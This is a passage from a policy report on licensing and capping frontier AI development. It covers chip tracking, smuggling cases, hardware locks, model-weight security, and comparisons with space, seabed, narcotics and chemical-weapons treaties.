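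The companies also haven't given evaluators everything they promised. Zvi writes that the laboratories gave evaluators some access, but less than employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Joint limits also face a legal obstacle. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination would need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

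By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles for a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that they include safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing, and government power to block unsafe models. That would amount to a national licence. Amodei still opposes a halt, but he now writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

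### The White House accord

The US administration chose an agreement without legal force. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four things:

- controls to monitor what its models can do during training and use, and to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
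- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the results

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable, and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

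The best argument for the accord is that six powerful companies accepted outside audits without a treaty, foreign inspectors or a vote in Congress. If the auditors find problems, regulators will have better evidence for writing rules. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Basu reports that Amodei called the accord "a start".

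The accord cannot replace a capability limit, because a company could fully comply and still train a model of any size. It also has no penalty for violations, and no Chinese developer signed it. The accord might make American companies race more carefully, but it gives governments no reason to believe that their rivals are holding back.

### Whether slower means safer

Advocates of a ban reply that pacing only postpones the danger. After Amodei's November essay, the American congressman Greg Casar wrote that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams. Miotti had already answered the September essay in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments to act before another warning shot.

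The proposed waiting period would considerably slow a runaway process in which AI systems build their own successors, but it would not stop it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts Anthropic's 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. Suppose that AI systems could one day design and train a successor in 30 days, and that every successor had to wait before it began work on the next. Without a wait, there would be about twelve generations a year. A 14-day wait would allow about eight, and a 90-day wait about three. Even the 90-day wait would therefore allow twelve generations in four years.

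Whether this matters depends on how long the safety work takes. If dangerous systems are three years away and pacing makes that six, there would be time for safety work that takes five years but not for work that takes twenty. Scher and colleagues think the work may take decades, but they also accept that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. So even on their view, extra time has some value, and the claim that a slower approach simply reaches the same danger is too strong.

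The claim is more convincing against fixed-length delays, because these end whether or not anyone has solved the problem. It is weaker against Amodei's newer proposal that companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance. If no company could meet the thresholds, development would stop, as it would under a cap. The result would depend on who sets the thresholds and whether the tests can detect a dangerous model. A conditional treaty faces the same difficulties.

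## How licences work on chips and on model weights

A licence limits a firm only if the authority can find the licensed asset and stop its use when the licence ends. This is easier with chips than with files such as model weights, and harder still with an algorithm, which an engineer can memorise. The table compares five AI assets on the properties that matter most to a licensing authority.

| Asset | Can the authority count it? | Can a holder copy it? | Can the authority find it? | Can the authority recall it? | Can two holders use it in full at once? |
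|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | No | Large clusters yes, small ones often not | Yes, by seizing them or switching them off | No |
| Chip factories | Yes, there are few | Only over years and at great cost | Yes | Yes, by closing them or withholding equipment | No |
| Model weights | Only the copies that holders declare | Yes, within hours | Rarely, once they leave a secure site | Not after publication | Yes |
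| Algorithms | No | Yes, by reading or remembering them | No | No | Yes |
| Data | Only declared collections | Yes | In part, since much of it is on the open web | No | Yes |

An authority that seizes chips takes their computing power away from the holder, but seizing one copy of a model's weights does not take the model out of use if someone else has another copy.

### Where the chips come from

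According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. Probably only two or three TSMC plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Those plants need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips use. Inspectors at these few sites could record nearly every new AI chip before it reached a customer.

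Scher and colleagues described the market in 2025, and it has since become less dependent on Nvidia. The research organisation Epoch AI found that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing capacity of 2 million H100s. A new chip designer makes little difference to inspectors unless it uses new factories. China has an emerging supply chain of its own, so tracking every new chip would require China's cooperation.

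### Finding clusters of different sizes

States would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues judge how hard clusters of different sizes would be to find. The table lists their judgments and adds the time each cluster would need to reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, and the power the chips alone would draw at 700 watts each.

| H100s in the cluster | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Can states find it? | When the draft expects registration |
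|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Easily | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 1.2 days | Probably | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Hard below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Very hard | Year 2 |

Satellites can identify the largest data centres by their buildings, waste heat and power lines. Scher and colleagues also suggest inspecting aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. For smaller sites, governments would depend on sales records, compulsory reports, whistleblowers and interviews with the technicians who install the equipment.

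These methods work best when a government is looking for chips that a company has hidden, and much less well when the government itself is hiding them, because foreign inspectors cannot search every building. The timetable therefore looks optimistic in giving authorities ten days to find every cluster of more than 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can find clusters of that size.

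A hidden cluster matters less under a higher cap. A thousand chips would need more than 30 years to exceed Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, compared with 12 days for the lower cap. A high cap is therefore easier to enforce with today's ability to find chips, even if it leaves a smaller safety margin.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. One of their reasons is that developers are learning to train a single model across many sites, so a violator might not need a large building.

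### Smuggled and rented chips

American export controls are the closest existing test of whether a licence can keep chips where they are supposed to be, and many chips have got past them. In October 2026, US prosecutors announced charges accusing the owner of a California computer company of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), he allegedly gave manufacturers papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, which exporters could supply without a licence, and then had freight companies send the servers on to China.

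One of his orders was for 27 servers with H100 chips, which cost about $7.6 million in total. At that price, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers. If each held eight chips, as is common, the whole shipment would contain about 8,500 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half.

Other cases involve people inside the industry. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers and described an Nvidia manager as the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). In March, American authorities had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips. He pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*.

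Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. An earlier study by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000.

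Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, since customs offices may classify or value the same goods differently.

This record counts against any plan that denies chips to states outside the agreement, as Belfield's would. It is less direct evidence about a treaty that includes China, because the Chinese government has had no reason to help enforce an American rule. As a member, China would have to declare those chips, but the other members would at first have a poor idea of how many to expect. The median estimate is enough for 660 clusters of 1,000 chips.

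Chinese companies can also rent remote access to chips abroad without smuggling anything. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, forecasts that this access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

The November 2026 American rule is meant to close this gap by making the licence depend on how the owner later uses the chips. It applies when a foreign data centre provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. An H100 counts for 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips that are already installed can come under the rule if the data centre starts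 serving such a customer. Governments can therefore attach conditions to a chip after its sale, but this condition works only if data centres check who their customers are and who owns those customers.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry like the one Belfield proposes would make diversion easier to notice. If a chip left a factory and never appeared at the declared data centre, inspectors would know which company to ask. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes also requiring chip holders to report what they use the chips for, and cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone renting large amounts of computing power.

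The chips could also help confirm their location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded request and times the reply. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Timings from several servers in different places can narrow the location down to a region. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

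The weak point is the secret key that each chip uses to sign its answers. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

A registry would also have to handle rapid growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that new capacity doubles every nine months, so chips sold before an agreement would soon be a small share of the total. Scher and colleagues argue that states would still have to find those chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips and not on their share.

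### Chips that stop without a licence

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "offline licensing", in which each chip has a budget of operations and stops or slows down when the budget runs out, much as in Aguirre's proposal. To renew the licence, the owner enters a code that the regulator has signed cryptographically. The owner can bring the code on a storage device, so the method also works in a data centre with no internet connection. The regulator can refuse to issue a new code if the owner has moved the chip to a forbidden country or broken a condition. Intel already sells processors with features that it can activate remotely after the sale.

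Used alone, a budget of this kind works well for shutting chips off but poorly for enforcing a compute cap. The company with 50,000 H100s carries out about 5 × 10^19 operations per second, so serving customers for 30 days takes about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. A licence for a month of permitted work would therefore also cover 130 training runs of 10^24 FLOP, and even a one-day licence would cover four.

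To enforce a cap, the hardware has to record what the operations were for. One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), seals each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. The processor attaches a receipt to every intermediate result, showing how much computation went into it, and passes the receipt to the next chip. An auditor could trace a finished model's receipts back to its random initial weights and add up the computation. This would also expose an owner who split a large run among many chips, provided every chip issued receipts.

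The circuits need not take up much space. In a related design that Ansari describes, thousands of locks are spread across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry the chip cannot work without. Each lock needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Securing the locks against a government with a well-equipped laboratory is much harder than fitting them on the chip.

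### What is ready

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. These are his ratings for the ones that matter most to licensing:

| Stage | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspections; export controls; cloud billing records; power monitoring for rough detection; licensing that relies on companies' own reports |
| Needs engineering | Chip registries; location checks in software; identity checks on cloud customers |
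| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip; off-switches that depend on a licence; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments sign; chips with built-in limits on networking |

Most of the tools a government needs to supervise its own companies are therefore available, but those that would let rival states trust each other without on-site inspectors are not. Ansari cites an estimate that the on-chip counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough data centres to have them. If a treaty took effect in 2027, its members could not rely on the counters before about 2032.

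Others expect faster progress. Scher and colleagues think that engineers could fit existing chips with monitoring devices in one to two years if states were already tracking those chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that a version of offline licensing could arrive as a software update within a year. But they rate its resistance to tampering as low, and owners could refuse the update. The estimates differ mainly because they assume different opponents. A software lock might be enough to stop a company that risks losing its business, but a government that wants to cheat would probably break it.

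Ansari argues that the hardware can be breakable as long as inspectors can see afterwards that somebody has tampered with it. The IAEA's seals on nuclear equipment work this way. Tamper evidence would deter a state that fears getting caught, but it would be much less useful against one that no longer cares, since a large cluster can exceed a low cap within hours.

A treaty should not depend on the MIRI draft's option of slowing the connections between chips, because training can work over slow connections. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research at Google DeepMind that trained models across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the bandwidth such training used to need, and got similar results. Ansari adds that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Slow connections would still inconvenience violators.

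### Keeping weights under a licence

A model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A thief could copy it over a 1 gigabit per second connection in less than two hours, and the developer might not notice.

Better security can change this. Scher and Thiergart think keeping weights inside a closely watched data centre is promising, because a government that wants to monitor all uses of a model has to know where every copy is. Customers would send questions and get answers, but the weights would never leave the data centre. They also describe groups of 128 chips that can exchange data freely among themselves but have only enough outside bandwidth to send text. They propose this to prevent large training runs, but it would also slow thieves. At 1 megabit per second, copying the same file would take 74 days.

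A stronger method, which Al Ramiah and colleagues call model locking, encrypts the weights while the chips are training the model. Only approved chips with the right key can then run the model, so a stolen file would be useless on any other machine. A regulator or several governments together can control the keys. The authority could then license weights almost as it licenses chips, because it can count the approved chips and switch them off.

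Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that model locking is one to five years away. It would not stop a developer from misusing its own model, or stop anyone who already had an unencrypted copy from using it. Scher and Thiergart list protection against theft among the measures that governments would have to start working on early.

Until such locks exist, a licence for weights mainly controls companies that the authority already knows about. This can work well. When the US government demanded an export licence for two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company took them offline. But Anthropic controlled access to both models and wanted to obey. The same demand would have had no effect on someone who had stolen the weights.

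A developer can also copy much of what a model does without taking its weights, by training a weaker model on its answers. This is called distillation. Ansari mentions it among the known ways round a computation threshold, since part of the weaker model's ability comes from computation that somebody else has already done. A provider can watch for customers who collect unusually large numbers of answers and close their accounts. Hidden marks in the text may later help to show where the answers came from. Neither method removes the ability from a competitor's model that has already learned it, so even a licensed and well-guarded service may pass on some of what its model can do.

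US export policy has recently moved away from licensing model weights. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule on chips also removed an export control on weights that the Biden administration had introduced. The government had already said it would not enforce that control, so the removal does not show that licensing weights had failed.

### Models that are already public

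No authority can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. By 2025, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and free programs could run compressed versions of them on home computers.

The MIRI draft restricts only large changes to such models, and it allows 16 unregistered H100s. Sixteen of these chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is enough for the 800-gigabyte model. They could also reach the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, so an owner could break that rule without having a cluster large enough to register.

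Chips still limit how many copies somebody can run at once. Gomes therefore wants governments to apply controls at the chip and let weights circulate. This would help against misuse that needs thousands of copies, such as large-scale automated fraud. It would not help if one copy on a small cluster could cause serious harm. In that case, the only effective licence is one that the developer must obtain before publishing the weights.

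Licensing a closed model also gains less time if a similar open model soon appears. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months, so an authority that restricted only the closed model could expect to delay wider access by roughly four months. The estimate is an average based on test results, and an open model with the same scores may be less useful in practice. A compute cap that also applied to open developers would avoid this problem for new models, but not for models that were already public when the cap began.

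### Better methods and the 16-chip line

Even a perfect chip registry would gradually lose its effect if better methods let people do more with fewer chips. The MIRI draft's line of 16 unregistered H100s would have to fall along with the computation needed for a given ability. If that computation falls by a factor of r each year, the line that gives the same protection after t years is

16 ÷ r^t

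and it reaches a single chip when

t = ln 16 ÷ ln r

The line falls below one chip within three years at the factor of 3 that Scher and colleagues use. Newer estimates of the factor are higher, at about 6 from Epoch AI and between 16 and 60 from a MIRI researcher.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Line after one year | Time until the line is one chip | Time 16 chips would need, two years from now, to match today's 10^24 FLOP |
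|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.3 chips | 2.5 years | 81 days |
| 6 times | 2.7 chips | 1.5 years | 20 days |
| 16 times | 1 chip | 1 year | 3 days |
| 60 times | 0.3 chips | 8 months | 5 hours |

The problem arises sooner with newer chips, because the line is measured in H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that each Broadcom chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s. At the slowest rate in the table, one of these chips would exceed the line after 20 months.

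The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 20, partly because it is hard to define what they measure. Researchers have to decide which test scores count as the same ability, and whether to include better training data as well as better methods. Training data can include answers from stronger models, which makes it much easier to catch up with an existing model than to build the first one of its kind. A high estimate may therefore describe developers catching up with existing models better than it describes progress at the frontier, but those developers are the main concern for a regulator worried about small hidden clusters.

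All these rates also come from a period when anyone could do research and publish it. The MIRI draft would restrict both, so the rate under a treaty should be lower, though nobody knows by how much. A cluster also wouldn't become dangerous as soon as it crossed the adjusted line, because Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP as a level below which they did not expect danger. But if the rate is 6 times a year or more, that margin would not last long, and a plan that did not restrict research would have to start monitoring ordinary computers much sooner than the older estimate implies.

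### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Governments would learn most about the hardware by giving licensed chips to a well-funded team and having it try to exceed the budget without leaving traces. Some of the simpler tools need similar tests. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the operators in that research were not trying to hide anything. He also found no published figures for how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

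States could test their ability to find chips by having one government secretly set up clusters of 100 and 1,000 chips for another's inspectors to look for. The resulting success rates would replace the words "probably" and "unclear" in the MIRI estimates. For weights, the most useful evidence would be whether a developer could go several years without professional attackers managing to copy its model.

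It is harder to predict how fast methods would improve under limits on research. Once the MIRI draft was in force, its technical body would provide some data by testing models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If models trained with the same amount of computation became only slightly more capable each year, the 16-chip threshold could last. But the tests would cover only declared models, so they would miss anything researchers had discovered in secret.

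## Licensed private exploitation under earlier treaties

Most of the proposals leave national governments to issue the licences. Even if chips can be counted reliably, a treaty could fail if a government licenses its firms too generously, or if a country stays outside and issues its own licences. Governments have faced both problems before. Treaties on outer space, the deep seabed, narcotic drugs, toxic chemicals and gases that damage the ozone layer all bind states to common rules, while licensed private firms carry out much of the regulated activity. None of these treaties established public ownership as broad as that in early atomic energy law.

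### Outer space

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars "national appropriation" of space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. A private mission therefore needs a government's permission, but the treaty does not limit how much anyone may launch, build or dig up.

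The Outer Space Treaty does not mention mining, and several states have passed their own laws on it. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets American citizens and companies own, use and sell the resources they recover in space. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021.

Luxembourg's law sets up a full licensing system, under which a company needs written government authorisation for each mission. The company must have its head office in Luxembourg, assess the risks and accept full liability for damage. Anyone who mines without permission faces up to five years in prison. The American act created the property right without a matching licence. Federal regulators review a spacecraft's payload before launch, but Congress only asked the president to report on which agencies should supervise mining itself. As late as August 2025, President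 Trump asked the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorise such missions.

States disagree about whether these laws are compatible with Article II. The United States argues that its ban covers resources only while they are in place. On this view, a company that collects lunar soil owns the soil without owning any of the Moon, much as a fishing crew owns its catch but not the sea. *Space Mining*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, quotes opponents of this reading. The head of the Russian space agency said in 2020 that privatising the Moon would be illegal, and Indonesia told a UN committee in 2021 that space resources are the common heritage of humankind.

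Opponents can add that a state cannot give a company rights that the state itself may not hold. A mine also keeps others out in practice, whatever its owner claims. Ice survives on the Moon only in craters that sunlight never reaches, and solar power is best on a few crater rims. Good sites are therefore scarce, and the first company to arrive at one might use it up.

*Space Mining* applies the standard rules for interpreting treaties and finds that they settle very little. Nobody uses the term "national appropriation" outside the treaty, so it has no ordinary meaning. Article VI neither supports property rights nor rules them out, and the preamble's aim of benefiting all peoples is compatible with either view. The chapter concludes that the American position is "at least tenable". But other readings may be tenable too, and Sandler (2025) points out in *Governing Outer Space* that no forum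 exists to decide between them.

The United States has therefore tried to build supporting practice. In 2020, NASA signed contracts to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, partly to set a precedent. The American-led Artemis Accords, non-binding principles with 59 signatories by December 2025, also treat extraction as lawful. Sandler doubts that major powers would accept such a custom as binding if it conflicted with their interests.

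The Moon Agreement of 1979 offered an alternative. It declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, and commits its members to set up an international regime once mining is about to become feasible. That regime would share the benefits fairly, with special regard for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploration. Members cannot own resources "in place", which the legal scholars Steven Freeland and Ram Jakhu take as a sign that removing them is allowed. *Space Mining* draws no conclusion from the wording, because the negotiators put the question off. Only a handful of states ratified the agreement, and according to Sandler none of them was a spacefaring power.

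No company has yet mined anything in space, so there has been nothing to divide, and other states have never had to decide whether to recognise a company's title to what it mined. In November 2022, Japan gave the company ispace the first licence under its new law, to collect lunar soil and sell it to NASA, but the lander crashed the following April. *Space Mining* warns that leaving the rules to national governments could produce "flag-of-convenience" states, where companies go for lenient supervision. Trager and colleagues have the same worry about AI, but their scheme would let an international body withdraw a lax state's certificate, and space law has no equivalent.

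### The deep seabed

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) is stricter. It makes the minerals of the international seabed the common heritage of humankind and puts the International Seabed Authority (ISA) in charge of them. No state or company can own the seabed. A company may explore or mine only with a contract from the ISA and the sponsorship of a member state, which must pass laws to keep the company within the rules. The company gets title to the minerals once it has lawfully recovered them.

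The company therefore answers to two authorities. In 2011, the international tribunal that hears seabed disputes advised that rich and poor sponsoring states have the same duties, because companies might otherwise seek sponsorship from states with lighter duties. A sponsoring state that has taken all the required care is not liable for damage its company causes.

The 1982 text also capped production, which was the closest thing in the seabed regime to a capability limit. A formula tied the permitted tonnage of seabed metal to growth in world demand for nickel, and the ISA would have shared out that tonnage through production authorisations. Industrial countries objected to this and other mining rules. In 1994, before any commercial mining had taken place, governments dropped the cap in a second agreement meant to bring those countries in.

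The United States still did not join. Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations* attributes this partly to concern about the mining rules. American companies instead come under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which Congress passed during the treaty negotiations. Under this act, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues exploration licences and commercial recovery permits to American citizens and companies, according to its *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*. It issued four exploration licences in 1984, of which Lockheed Martin still holds two. As of July 2026, NOAA had never issued a recovery permit.

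In April 2025, President Trump's *Executive Order 14285* (2025) ordered NOAA to speed up the process. It also asked for a report on whether an international mechanism for sharing the benefits would be feasible, so the administration did not reject that part of the treaty's purpose outright. In January 2026, NOAA changed its rules to let a company apply for the licence and the permit together.

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through an American subsidiary the next day. It asked for 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in its earlier application. The area is in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a part of the Pacific rich in metal-bearing nodules. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that the requested area partly overlaps areas where two of the group's other subsidiaries hold ISA contracts. Nauru and Tonga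 sponsor those contracts.

NOAA found in May that the application was complete and held a public hearing in October. It must next decide whether to certify that the company has the money, the technology and an adequate plan. An environmental impact statement comes after that, as Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Opens Public Comment on The Metals Company USA Deep Seabed Mining* explains. On 9 November, the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). That decision is more likely to be the certification than the permit. A NOAA official told a conference in Japan to expect the first certification within two months and the first permit within twelve, according to *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a post by the industry commentator amandavandyke.

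Other companies have followed. Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, count about a dozen applications to NOAA from at least seven companies since April 2025, nine of them apparently still active. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the areas that companies hold or seek under American law add up to about half as much as the 1.23 million square kilometres under ISA contracts. Some of the areas under American law overlap each other. About 80,000 square kilometres overlap areas that the ISA has reserved to benefit developing countries, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*.

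NOAA told Alberts and Alegría that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, which countries may exercise with reasonable regard for others. The ISA's Secretary-General had already warned in 2025 that any unilateral mining would violate international law. The United States can reply that it never accepted the treaty's mining rules. Its opponents would have to show that those rules have become customary law that binds non-members. They have a fair case, because nearly every country has joined the treaty.

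The ISA has little power over this. It has opened inquiries into whether the two subsidiaries have broken their contracts. The subsidiaries took the ISA to the tribunal, which on 18 July 2026 ordered it to follow due process and give them the information they needed to answer, but refused to suspend the inquiries (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case*, 2026). Two days later, the ISA's Council approved a five-year extension of the Nauru-sponsored contract, which took effect on 22 July (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Several governments insisted that the extension did not settle the question of compliance.

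The same corporate group can therefore keep its international contract while asking the United States for permission to mine outside the international system. Greenpeace complained that data collected under the ISA contract had informed the American application. A firm with one AI laboratory in a treaty state and another outside could similarly use research from the first laboratory in the second.

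The ISA's slowness has made the American route more attractive. The ISA issued its first exploration contract in 2001 and is still negotiating the rules for commercial mining, while 46 countries want a moratorium or a pause. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many contractors have spent much less on exploration than they planned, and that they blame the missing rules. But nobody has mined commercially under either system, so the American licences have not yet led to a breach of the international limit in practice. A company that mines under an American licence may also have fewer buyers, because members of the convention may not recognise title to minerals taken outside its rules. That would matter less if the company could sell everything it produced in the United States.

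### Narcotic drugs

Drug makers work under a limit on quantities. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (1961) requires states to restrict the production, trade and use of drugs such as morphine to medical and scientific purposes. Each government estimates every year how much of each drug its country will need, and the International Narcotics Control Board, a panel of independent experts, reviews the estimates. The Board can set an estimate itself for a country that does not submit one. Leaving aside a few special purposes, Article 21 then limits the country's supply for the year:

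manufacture + imports ≤ medical and scientific use + use in making other drugs + exports + permitted additions to stock

Governments pass this limit on to companies. Under Article 29, they must license manufacturers and their premises, and give each manufacturer periodic permits that specify the kinds and amounts of drugs it may make. Every international shipment needs authorisation from both the importing and the exporting government. If a country receives more than its estimates allow, the Board can notify the other members, who must then stop most further exports of the drug to that country.

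Companies own the drugs they make. Raw opium is an exception, because Article 23 requires a state agency to buy the whole crop from licensed farmers and take possession of it within four months of the harvest.

In the United States, the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 turns the national limit into company quotas. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the manufacturers, sets a total for each of the most tightly controlled drugs and gives each manufacturer a share. For 2013, it set the total for the painkiller oxycodone at about 150 tonnes.

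That figure was far too high. The Justice Department's Inspector General found in 2019 that the oxycodone quota had more than quadrupled between 2002 and 2013 while deaths from opioid overdoses were rising. The DEA did not cut the quota substantially until 2017. Manufacturers could stay within their quotas throughout because the quotas followed medical demand, which included prescriptions that doctors should never have written. In 2018, Congress told the DEA to estimate how much of five common opioids people were diverting to illegal use, and to take this into account when setting quotas.

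An AI regulator could repeat this mistake if it set computing allowances according to customer demand. Its main source of evidence about legitimate need would be the companies it licensed.

Quotas have also failed by leaving some countries with too little. A commission of the medical journal The Lancet found in 2017 that countries with the poorest half of the world's population received about 1 percent of the morphine-equivalent opioids distributed for medicine. The convention is only partly to blame, since poverty and a shortage of doctors also keep patients from getting painkillers. Still, the case shows that a global permit system can leave poor countries with very little even when it is meant to ensure supply.

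The convention has been fairly good at keeping legal drugs in legal international trade, and the Board rarely finds diversion there. But it could not stop people from producing drugs outside the system. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that farmers illegally produced about 10,000 tonnes of opium in 2017. A licensing regime for AI would likewise face both companies that want to keep their licences and people who never apply for one.

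### Toxic chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows a large private chemical industry to continue. It defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose, so a toxic chemical is allowed if its type and quantity fit a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine. Because inspectors cannot observe a company's intentions, the convention also includes three lists of chemicals, each with its own thresholds.

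| List | Example | Main quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin | At most 1 tonne per country at any time; a research or medical laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year without declaring it |
| Schedule 2: some industrial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Declaration above 1 tonne a year; inspection above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: large industrial uses | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year; inspection above 200 tonnes |

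Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may approve laboratories that make more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine, but each laboratory may make no more than 10 kilograms a year. The convention does not limit how much of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical a company can make. A company can make any amount of phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, provided that it reports its production and lets inspectors in.

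Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies own their plants and products. National authorities collect the declarations, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit selected sites. In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 applies the treaty's bans to individuals and companies, with penalties up to life imprisonment, or death if the offence kills someone. Plants report to the Commerce Department. If an owner refuses an inspection, the government can ask a court for a warrant.

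The same act takes back some of what the United States had agreed to. It lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a veto the convention does not contain, and it forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory abroad. If an AI treaty relied on national statutes, countries could weaken it in the same way, most likely where inspectors wanted to see training code or copy a model.

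By July 2023, members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. Those weapons belonged to governments, so their destruction is little evidence of whether licences restrain companies. Inspectors have also visited chemical plants thousands of times and are not known to have caught a company making weapons, which is better evidence. The serious violations have come from states. Syria joined in 2013, and the organisation's investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is not on any of the lists because too many industries need it.

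No member has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any site in another member state. Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The MIRI draft puts inspectors on site from the start, so it at least does not depend on one government being willing to accuse another.

### Gases that damage the ozone layer

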